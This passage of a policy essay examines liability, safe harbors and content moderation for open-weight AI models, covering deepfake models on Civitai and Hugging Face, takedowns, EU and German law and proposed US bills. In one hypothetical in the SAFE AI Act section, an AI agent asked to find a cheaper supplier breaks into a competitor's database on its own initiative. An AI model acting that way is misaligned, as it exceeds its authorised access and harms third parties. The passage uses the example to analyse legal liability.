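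Filtering the training data is not a complete solution either. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that some models can produce images of child sexual abuse even after such filtering. Other people can also retrain a published model, so the developer should test what the model can do after hostile retraining. A test of the original version is a poor guide to what an abuser's version can do.

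After release, a corrected version helps only those who switch to it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face about two years later. Some of these were probably software fetching the same file again, but old versions clearly stay in use. A published warning is useful to a business that has built an honest product on the model and wants to fix it, but it won't influence the man who made pictures of Clara.

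### Model hosts as intermediaries

Model hosts are much closer to the companies lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the safe harbors. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai as platforms for user-generated content, where the content is software. A user uploads a file, and the host stores it at a fixed address and can delete it or close the user's account.

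In Europe, the Digital Services Act's ordinary rules for hosts, including notice and action, apply to sites that host model weights. The duties for the largest platforms mostly do not, because far fewer people download models than may see their output. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million monthly users in the EU in August 2023, about a quarter of the threshold for those duties.

Some notices to a model host are easy to judge. If a model has memorized a copyrighted text or an illegal picture from its training data and reproduces it on a simple request, Gorwa and Veale think storing the model is much the same as storing the text or picture. British law on indecent images of children already covers data that someone can convert into such an image. A program with only one purpose is also a fairly clear case. In 2019, GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs, after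 users flagged them. Several copies were still on the site in late 2023, so enforcement can be incomplete even in clear cases.

Most models are harder to judge because their legality depends on what the downloader does. A face-swapping program can put a politician into a satirical film or a classmate into pornography. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a host could consider the developer's stated purpose, past misuse, or likely misuse. The stated purpose is the easiest to check, but an uploader can lie about it. To learn about past misuse, the host would have to find out what happens on strangers' computers. If it judged models by what they could do, it might have to remove nearly every capable image generator.

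If Clara complained about an add-on with her name and sexual sample pictures, her notice might be clear enough to give the host knowledge under the Digital Services Act. A notice about the general image model almost certainly would not be clear enough, even though the man needed both files.

### Licenses that restrict use

Developers have tried to use licenses to control how their models are used after release. The OpenRAIL licenses, which Hugging Face has promoted, forbid uses such as predicting who will commit a crime or making realistic pictures of people without disclosing that the pictures are synthetic. Hugging Face's content policy allows it to restrict material that violates an applicable license, including by taking it down.

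Relying on complaints to the host works less well for use-based licenses than for copyright. A copyright owner complains that a copy exists, which the host can check. A complaint under a use-based license may be about what somebody did with the model on their own computer, which is harder to check. The developer also has little reason to pursue people who violate the license for a model it gave away, so enforcement falls to the host. Gorwa and Veale conclude that such licenses then become "more expensive, less consistent, and more narrowly applicable forms of content moderation".

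Licenses can also lead to over-removal. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that apparently let users make recordings of China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. It cited a ban on "religious and political activities" in the license of a tool used to build the model. Hugging Face later said that the rightsholder had requested the removal, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials were behind the request. GitHub had apparently refused to remove similar voice models worldwide in response to a Chinese request based on the country's laws. A request based on an unusual license term may therefore have led to a removal that one based on a foreign speech law could not.

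Hosts also have milder options than deletion. They can require an account, hide a model from search results or disable the demo that lets visitors try it in a browser. Hugging Face first proposed adding stronger disclaimers to GPT-4chan, a chatbot trained on posts from an extremist section of 4chan, and disabling its demo. It then blocked access completely. Disabling a demo deters curious visitors but not people who know how to run a downloaded model.

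### Deepfake models on Civitai

Hawkins and colleagues counted the models of real people available for download, using data up to December 2024. On Civitai they found 34,439 with the tag "Celebrity", which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times. They also examined 2,083 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face in detail. These were versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another open image generator, and 96% targeted women. Not all of the people were famous, and one person with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

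The researchers judged the models by their names, tags and descriptions. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any pictures, so they can't say how many of the models people used for sexual images. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but few openly mentioned nudity, and uploaders had a reason to be discreet. Download counts don't measure the harm either, since one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures.

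Civitai's rules banned suggestive pictures of real people on the site, but not models that could produce such pictures elsewhere, so an upload complied as long as its sample pictures were decent. Hugging Face's written rules were stricter and prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, yet the researchers still found nearly 200 deepfake models there.

Uploading was also quite concentrated. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 users, one of whom uploaded 975, nearly 3% of the total. Closing a few accounts under a repeat-violator policy could therefore have removed many models, though about half of the uploaders had shared only one.

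Besides hosting models, Civitai ran a system of "bounties", in which users offered on-site currency to whoever best fulfilled a request. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) analyzed 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025 in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*. In 323 of them, users wanted deepfakes of real people, including some explicit ones despite Civitai's rules. A host that organizes payment for a model is harder to regard as a neutral intermediary. In the Ultraman case in Hangzhou, the court likewise counted membership fees and rewards for publishing models against the platform.

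### Pressure from payment firms

Civitai changed its rules in the spring of 2025, mainly because of pressure from payment processors. It first stopped users from earning money with content showing real people and made that content harder to find (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Its card processor dropped it anyway, and card payments stopped on May 23 (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). The same month, Civitai banned models designed to generate the likeness of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Tensor.Art, another model host, announced similar restrictions under the same kind of pressure and called them temporary (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

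Payment firms can act faster than courts because they do not have to prove that anything is illegal, but this also means they can press hosts to remove lawful material. Their pressure led Civitai to ban depictions of incest and several fetishes, some of which may be lawful. A host in the EU must give the uploader reasons for a removal, but a card processor that demands the removal does not have to. Card processors also have no leverage over a free archive that takes no card payments.

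### Where the removed models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the banned models, and users organized to save copies. More than 5,000 of the models later turned up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), the broadest count so far, covers eight model hubs. By the end of May 2026, it had identified 23,947 image models advertised for a purpose that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. About 41% had copies on other hubs. Almost 2,900 (12%) were still available through an archive site after being banned from the hub where they first appeared. The archive has no published content policy. It mostly links to files stored elsewhere, so removing an entry there may leave the file online, as with a link in a search engine.

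Not all of the 23,947 models are dangerous, because some hubs restrict ordinary pornography, which is legal in many countries. The researchers also counted each version and copy separately. Only 935 of the models depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 such models on Civitai alone, but the two teams searched in different ways, so the difference does not measure the effect of Civitai's ban. Wang and colleagues found 621 models of any prohibited kind on Hugging Face. Either Hugging Face had removed most of the 5,000 re-uploads by then, or a keyword search misses models whose uploaders avoid obvious words.

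*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied models that people shared on 4chan for generating sexual images. Nearly 99% of these models were available on a single archive, and 63% of those had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. Deletion therefore often comes too late, though 63% is not the survival rate of all removed models, since people on the forum would naturally share links that work. The study recommends that hosts concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication.

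A host could hold a new user's first uploads for review, or compare files with a shared list of models that other hosts have banned. The EU's ban on general monitoring duties would not prevent such voluntary checks.

Removal can still make abuse less convenient. For *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues collected 282,154 comments from 4chan threads about sexual deepfakes. The threads contained 17,702 requests for someone to generate a picture, and only 62 got a picture in reply. The software that sorted the comments probably missed some replies, and others may have been private. Even so, somebody without a working model apparently can't count on strangers for help. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly two months after Civitai's ban, but the data begin after the ban, so the rise is weak evidence of displacement.

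### Companies that run open models for others

Many people would rather pay for a website or an API than install a model. Wang and colleagues found two API companies that offered 3,930 of the models in their collection. Such a company can filter requests, close accounts and report suspected crimes much as OpenAI can. It also chooses which models to offer, so it could check its catalog against the models that hosts have banned without surveilling customers.

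Companies that host an open model for customers are best placed to monitor it after deployment. However, they monitor only their own customers, and a customer who loses an account may be able to run the same model at home. The rules should therefore apply to whoever runs the model, even if someone else trained it.

App stores see less, because they can read an app's description and test it but don't receive the prompts. Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found more than 100 nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores, so the stores clearly have work to do. Removing an app makes it harder to find but may leave its website running. Ding and colleagues' map of eleven kinds of technology behind these images also includes search engines and advertising platforms, which help customers find such services.

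Victims often complain first to the sites where people post the pictures. In Clara's case, a social network covered by the Take It Down Act would have 48 hours after her request to remove a picture. The picture probably would not show which model produced it. But if the network suggested that she also search the main model hosts for her name, she might find the add-on and have it deleted. Deleting it would not affect the man's copy, but it would make it harder for others to get one.

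American law does little to encourage this cooperation. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the law holds accountable the people who post such pictures and the platforms that host them, but it mostly does not reach those who distribute the tools.

### The AI Act's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open models from some duties because publishing a model already makes it more transparent. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model normally has to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there. Providers are exempt from these duties if they publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. They must still have a copyright policy and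 publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude models from the exemption if they cost money or their license allows only research or noncommercial use.

A model with systemic risk loses these exemptions, and Article 55 applies to it in full. Publishing its weights lets outsiders study a danger, but it does not make a cyberattack or a biological weapon less likely. According to one of the act's recitals, a provider may also find it harder to take the necessary measures after an open release.

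The provider has to keep assessing risks mostly without usage logs, unless it also runs the model in its own app or API. It can still use the other sources of evidence in the Code of Practice, such as outside reports and public forums. Suppose a security firm finds that criminals are using an open model to write a new kind of malware. The provider can reproduce the problem, report the incident, warn the makers of the vulnerable software and change the next version of the model. Warning the software makers may help most, because patched software is safer from every copy of the model.

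The code also calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as retraining, taking into account how the provider releases the model. It lists holding back the weights at first as one option. A provider could run the model on its own servers for six months, study how people misuse it, and only then decide whether to publish the weights. This is a sensible use of hosted monitoring, though a filtered service will not reveal everything people would do without the filters.

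Few of these duties apply to the models on Civitai. Training Stable Diffusion took far less computing power than the act's threshold for systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains a model becomes a provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Training an add-on like the one of Clara takes a tiny fraction of that. Gorwa and Veale add that the act treats model hosts as neither developers nor users, although the EU's product-safety rules allow authorities to order takedowns and require intermediaries to cooperate.

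### Could a developer be prosecuted?

Criminal law may affect open-weight developers that the AI Act leaves alone. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) ask who would be liable under German law if someone used an image model to make realistic child sexual abuse material. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analyzed hypothetical cases and then resolved their differences. Their conclusions are expert opinion, and courts may disagree.

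Under German law, the main offender is the user. The person responsible for the model, such as an independent developer or the head of a company, could be guilty of aiding and abetting, but the company itself cannot commit a crime. Carelessness is not enough for a conviction. But prosecutors would not have to show that this person wanted the abuse, because knowingly accepting the risk can count as intent.

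The developer's safeguards are therefore important evidence. If they match the state of the art and reduce the risk to a tolerable level, aiding and abetting is unlikely. Missing or outdated safeguards may suggest that the developer accepted the risk. A clause in the terms of use that forbids such images gives no protection, and prosecutors could use it to show that the developer foresaw the danger. As in the moderation dilemma, acknowledging a problem can increase legal risk, but ignoring it is no safer here because a technically experienced developer could hardly claim to be unaware of it.

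If a third party retrains the model, liability shifts mainly to that person. Someone who publishes an add-on made for abuse material would find it very hard to deny intent. The developer's location may not matter much, since German law allows prosecution for this crime even when it happens abroad and involves no Germans.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues would judge a hosted model's safeguards each time a user makes a request. Partly for this reason, they advise providers to prefer hosting, which raises the question of whether liability would discourage open release. They would judge a downloadable model's safeguards at the time of download. A developer who publishes a model with the best available safeguards in 2026 would be in a good position if someone downloads it that year and misuses it in 2029. If someone downloads the same file from the developer's page in 2029, the safeguards would have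 to meet the 2029 standard. Developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but they would have a good reason to stop offering old models.

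## What would a safe harbor for AI providers offer, and would it discourage open release?

German prosecutors would examine a developer's safeguards only after someone had misused the model. With a safe harbor, the developer would know in advance which steps protect it from which lawsuits. Existing safe harbors give AI providers little of this certainty about what their models write, so lawmakers can still offer it in return for monitoring. But some developers could avoid monitoring altogether by publishing their models' weights.

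### Six proposals

Two proposals, both still academic suggestions, would adapt platform law to AI. *From safe harbours to AI harbours* (Lin and Guan, 2025) proposes extending the conditional protection from liability in section 512 of the DMCA to generative AI. Bassini and Palumbo, writing for Verfassungsblog, would give AI services in the EU the same protection from liability as hosts if they accept duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

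Two others are bills. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as in committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025. It would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defense in court, but it did not pass that year.

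The White House framework of March 20, 2026, advises against state laws that hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of a model, according to Tran. Congress has not enacted it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would instead add liability. The draft shows what Congress might do if it offers no liability shield.

| Proposal | Liability lifted | Conditions | Who checks | What an open-weight developer must do |
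|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI harbour | Copyright claims over output | Separate duties for data suppliers, developers and deployers | A new division of the US Copyright Office | Curate the training data, limit memorization, add watermarks |
| DSA exchange | Liability for illegal output, as for a host | Notice and action, plus systemic-risk duties for the largest services | EU and national regulators | Unclear, because the duties apply to services |
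| RISE Act | Claims over errors in professional work | Publish documents about the model and update them | Nobody in advance; a court if someone sues | Publish the same documents |
| SB 813, early version | Claims for injury and property damage | Certification | Private bodies approved by the state | Have the model certified |
| White House framework | State-law liability for third parties' unlawful use | None | Nobody | Nothing |
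| SAFE AI Act | None | No shield to qualify for | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Meet government safety standards before release |

### What the shields would cover

The RISE Act covers mistakes by AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use for their clients. Suppose a doctor asks an AI product whether two drugs are safe together, and it misses a dangerous interaction. The patient could still sue the doctor, but usually not the developer. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from Senator Lummis's office, argues that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use the developers' tools responsibly.

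To qualify, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, tests and limitations. It must also publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including any hidden ones, and tell professionals about known failures. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) excludes recklessness and willful misconduct from the immunity.

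The act comes closest to requiring post-deployment monitoring by giving developers 30 days to update these documents after they discover a serious new kind of failure. If the developer learns about the drug error on March 1 and has not disclosed it by April, it loses its immunity for an April injury that a warning would have prevented. But the deadline starts when the developer discovers a failure, so a developer that never looks for failures has little to update. Requiring developers to collect and check error reports from doctors would fix this. The shield would do nothing about most misuse, since people who plan shootings or run scams are not serving clients as licensed professionals.

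Lin and Guan's AI harbour divides duties among the data supplier, the developer and the deployer. If a chatbot reproduces a newspaper article, for example, the supplier should have disclosed where the article came from, and the developer should have kept the model from memorizing it. The deployer would have to filter the output, handle the newspaper's complaint and close the accounts of users who keep extracting articles. The new division of the Copyright Office would certify and audit each company and endorse technical standards that the industry helps develop.

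Most of the developer's duties under this plan come before release, so an open-weight developer could carry them out, but people who run their own copies can often turn off watermarks. Nobody would filter what a person generates at home. Certification might also overwhelm a small office if everyone who shares a retrained model counts as a developer. On Civitai, thousands of people had uploaded models just of celebrities. The shield covers only copyright claims over outputs, and Lin and Guan mostly leave aside whether the training was lawful.

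Bassini and Palumbo's shield is much broader because it would cover illegal output in general. They call it a "stick-and-carrot" approach and think it would especially help small and medium-sized companies, which would get the protection without the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission has since designated ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, under the DSA. OpenAI will therefore have those duties without any new shield, though the EU could have required them in exchange for one.

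Victims would bear some of their losses under such a shield. The rental applicant with the invented fraud conviction could send a notice to make the provider correct the error, but she probably could not recover damages for the flat she had already lost.

SB 813 relied on private certifiers, which can revise their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backed the bill, praises a newer federal bill for similar reasons. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could also weaken the standards, because developers would prefer the certifier with the loosest requirements. The state could withdraw its approval of a certifier if the models it certified kept causing harm. That might work for frequent injuries, but a careless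 certifier could go years without a catastrophe.

### Could a federal shield block state monitoring rules?

The White House framework would remove a great deal of liability and require nothing in return. It resembles the ordinary principle in product law that a company is generally not liable for what others do with a product it lawfully sells. States could still enforce their existing laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

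Tran explains that a chatbot's output depends on both its design and the user's input. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have protocols for users in crisis. Tran expects a duty that specific to survive a federal ban on liability for third parties' conduct. A state law that required providers to monitor use continuously and adapt their safeguards would be easier to challenge, because a provider could argue that the state was punishing it for what users did.

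A state might require providers to look for patterns of romance fraud and respond to them. A provider that ignored thousands of similar conversations would breach that duty, but every loss would also involve a fraudster's crime. If Congress adopts the White House's recommendation, it should add that a state may penalize a provider for failing to monitor. Otherwise the recommended rule about other people's crimes could prevent states from regulating how providers themselves act.

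### Congress considers more liability

In September 2026, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A House Democrat has put forward a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

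*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, a departure from the White House's March recommendation.

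The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent to find a cheaper supplier, and the agent breaks into a competitor's database to read its price list. Nobody asked for the break-in, so the competitor could presumably sue the developer. If a criminal had ordered the break-in, the criminal would have intended it, and the rule might not apply. Congress could therefore combine this rule with a shield for third-party misuse. It would be harder to decide who is liable if someone had retrained a downloaded model, because either the original model or the retraining might have caused the break-in.

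The draft could still change, since its sponsors say they are seeking advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. Anthropic is revising its own AI safety bill, which would override some state laws, after safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

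The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, would create consequences for developers that breach their other duties. A conditional safe harbor is compatible with this view as long as companies that fail the conditions remain liable. But the conditions would have to be strict enough that meeting them makes severe harm less likely.

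The strictest liability proposal is a model bill for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. A catastrophe could be 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage within a year, or a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

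Strict liability avoids the moderation dilemma in such cases because the developer has to pay whether or not it knew about the danger, so it gains nothing by not looking for it. But if a developer worth $2 billion releases a model that could cause $100 billion in damage, it can't pay for most of that damage. The threat of a lawsuit then covers only a fraction of the risk, and the bill doesn't require insurance for the rest.

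### When publishing the weights is cheaper

Suppose a developer hosts a model and expects lawsuits over misuse to cost $50 million a year (all figures here are invented). Suppose Congress then limits liability for providers that monitor their users. Monitoring costs $20 million and leaves $5 million in expected liability, so the total falls to $25 million. If the developer instead publishes the weights and stops hosting the model, it expects to pay only $2 million, because victims can rarely trace the misuse to its model.

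The last column shows what happens if lawmakers try to close this escape route by treating release without monitoring as a fault in itself.

| Developer's choice | Yearly cost without a shield | Yearly cost with a shield for monitored hosting | Yearly cost if release without monitoring is also a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host without monitoring | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Host and monitor | $20 million plus remaining liability | $25 million | $25 million |
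| Publish the weights | $2 million | $2 million | $60 million |

The shield gives a developer that hosts its model a good reason to monitor, because monitoring halves its costs. But publishing the weights would save it another $23 million. This incentive to publish comes from the low liability for harm that nobody can trace, not from the shield. Without the shield, publishing would save $48 million.

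Few large providers would release a model openly just to save $23 million, because they would lose much of the income from selling access to it. The saving matters more to a developer that earns little from hosting, or to one that makes its money from other products, such as chips or advertising, and wants its model to be widely used.

In the last column, publishing costs $35 million more than monitored hosting. Nobody can monitor copies on other people's computers, so every open release would count as a fault, however carefully the developer had tested the model. A company that expected open release to bring in more than $35 million a year might still publish, but a university or charity probably could not.

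Both $2 million and $60 million could be the wrong charge. If the published model causes $40 million of harm a year, a developer that pays $2 million leaves victims with almost all of the loss. A $60 million charge could prevent a release that causes only $3 million of harm and has benefits far greater than that. So lawmakers would need at least a rough estimate of how much harm a release adds beyond the harm people can already do with other models.

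### How much does another open model add?

Whether a safe harbor would discourage open release depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that cheaper Chinese open-weight models are eroding the commercial edge of the big American labs. Many customers presumably find these models good enough.

Competition from open Chinese models weakens the case for holding back an ordinary American release. If a Chinese developer has already published a more capable model, a criminal who can't download the American one can use the Chinese one instead. Open models also limit what monitoring can achieve, because someone banned from a hosted service may be able to run a similar model at home.

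Still, a short delay before open models catch up can be valuable. A software company could use a closed model to find and fix flaws in its products before others can find them with an open model. And a developer can't say that a dangerous ability is already available if its own release would be the first to make it so. A law could therefore set stricter conditions for a model that can do serious harm beyond the reach of existing open models, and lighter ones for a model that only matches them.

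### The case for and against openness

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed a letter supporting open-weight AI, according to Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026). They argued that downloadable models expand access, strengthen competition and give users more control, and they asked lawmakers to target real risks instead of imposing sweeping restrictions. Techdirt reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days after the letter came out, while Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, had not signed by late July.

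Companies on both sides of this debate have commercial interests in it. Stokel-Walker points out that the big American labs are warning about risk just as they face cheaper competition from open-weight models. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it does not make them false. Some supporters of open weights also stand to gain. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people run these models on.

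Privacy is an especially strong argument for open release, because a safe harbor would reward providers for monitoring their users. A lawyer who runs a model on the firm's own computer doesn't have to send a client's papers to an AI company, where an employee might read them. Open release also lets researchers study a model's internals and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. A business can move an open model to another hosting company if the first raises its prices.

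The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it, even if the model turns out to give useful help with a biological weapon. Warning signs are also harder to find. If the people behind the Russian influence campaign that OpenAI uncovered had run an open model on their own computers, no provider would have had accounts to examine.

For a model whose worst likely uses are spam and libel, the benefits of openness probably outweigh the loss of control. The loss of control outweighs the benefits when a model could help kill thousands of people, because a single misuse could do more harm than all the good that comes from openness. Most models are somewhere in between, which is a reason to vary the conditions instead of banning open release or exempting it completely.

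### Conditions that an open-weight developer can meet

Slater writes that proposals for AI rules too often assume that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. Open-source development often works differently. In recent debates in California, open-source developers pointed out these mismatches and persuaded lawmakers to change the bills without giving up the bills' safety goals. Slater adds that this work takes technical and legal expertise.

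A safe harbor could set separate terms for open release that require only what the developer can do. Before publishing a model, the developer would retrain it as an attacker might, test the result, and let an independent evaluator repeat the tests. After release, the developer would accept reports of flaws, warn the public about serious ones, and stop offering any version it knows is dangerous. In return, the safe harbor would protect the developer from lawsuits over other people's misuse of the copies.

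In the illustrative example, suppose these steps cost $10 million a year and leave $10 million in liability, while release without them still carries $60 million in liability. Releasing the model with these steps would then cost $20 million, close to the $25 million for monitored hosting, so the developer could choose between the two mainly on other grounds, such as income or research value. The test before release is the weak point, because people may later retrain the model in ways no evaluator tried.

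Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so the moment of release is very important. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints for the same reason. A safe harbor could require an evaluator's approval before release for the most dangerous models, since withdrawing legal protection later would not bring back copies already downloaded.

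Lawmakers would also have to decide how long a developer remains responsible. The Future of Life Institute's model bill makes an open-weight developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by modified versions. A time limit is sensible, because an old model adds less danger as better ones become available. But the bill's general rule for frontier developers has no time limit, and it is unclear whether the five-year limit narrows that rule for open releases. If it does, a developer's liability would eventually end for models whose weights it has published but continue for models it only hosts.

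### Companies that run someone else's model

The same model bill exempts companies that host or run a model they did not develop, if they are independent of the developer. Other laws could still make them liable. The exemption protects small businesses that can't test a powerful model themselves. But it also shifts pressure onto a developer that can't see what customers are doing, and away from companies that can.

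Lin and Guan's division of responsibility by role suits open models better. The developer would be responsible for what it tested and published, while a company that runs the model for customers would handle complaints and close abusive accounts. That company could get the same protection as a provider that hosts its own model if it monitored its customers equally well. A site that distributes model files can't see how people use them, so it would need different conditions, such as acting on notices about the files.

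### Thresholds and small developers

Thresholds can keep small developers out of rules written for large ones, but a revenue threshold may also exempt developers of powerful open models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would cover only frontier developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue. Comparable state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford but a poor guide to danger, because a developer that gives away a powerful model may earn little from it.

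The Future of Life Institute's bill instead uses computing power and capability, covering developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run and control a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Computing power is easy to measure, but a developer can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and get much of its ability with less computing power. Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but someone has to test for it. It would make sense for the safety tests a developer must pass to depend on capability, and for the amount of paperwork and staff the law can require to depend on revenue.

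In *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, Cistulli argues that narrowing Section 230 would hurt start-ups most, because they can least afford lawsuits and compliance. Cistulli proposes scaling duties to the AI system's risk and the company's capacity, and adding "sandboxes" where companies can experiment. The study of cloud computing investment, though it concerned copyright, makes it plausible that legal certainty helps start-ups.

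However, an expensive shield could put start-ups at a disadvantage. If monitoring costs $20 million, a start-up with $1 million in expected liability will go without the shield, while its largest competitor pays for the monitoring and gets it. Investors might prefer the competitor because nobody can sue it. A start-up that builds on another company's API should therefore be able to rely partly on that company's monitoring. To qualify for the shield, the start-up could pass along an identifier for each user, answer complaints, and report deaths and serious injuries. A student who publishes a small retrained model could qualify by describing what the model was trained to do and responding to notices about it.
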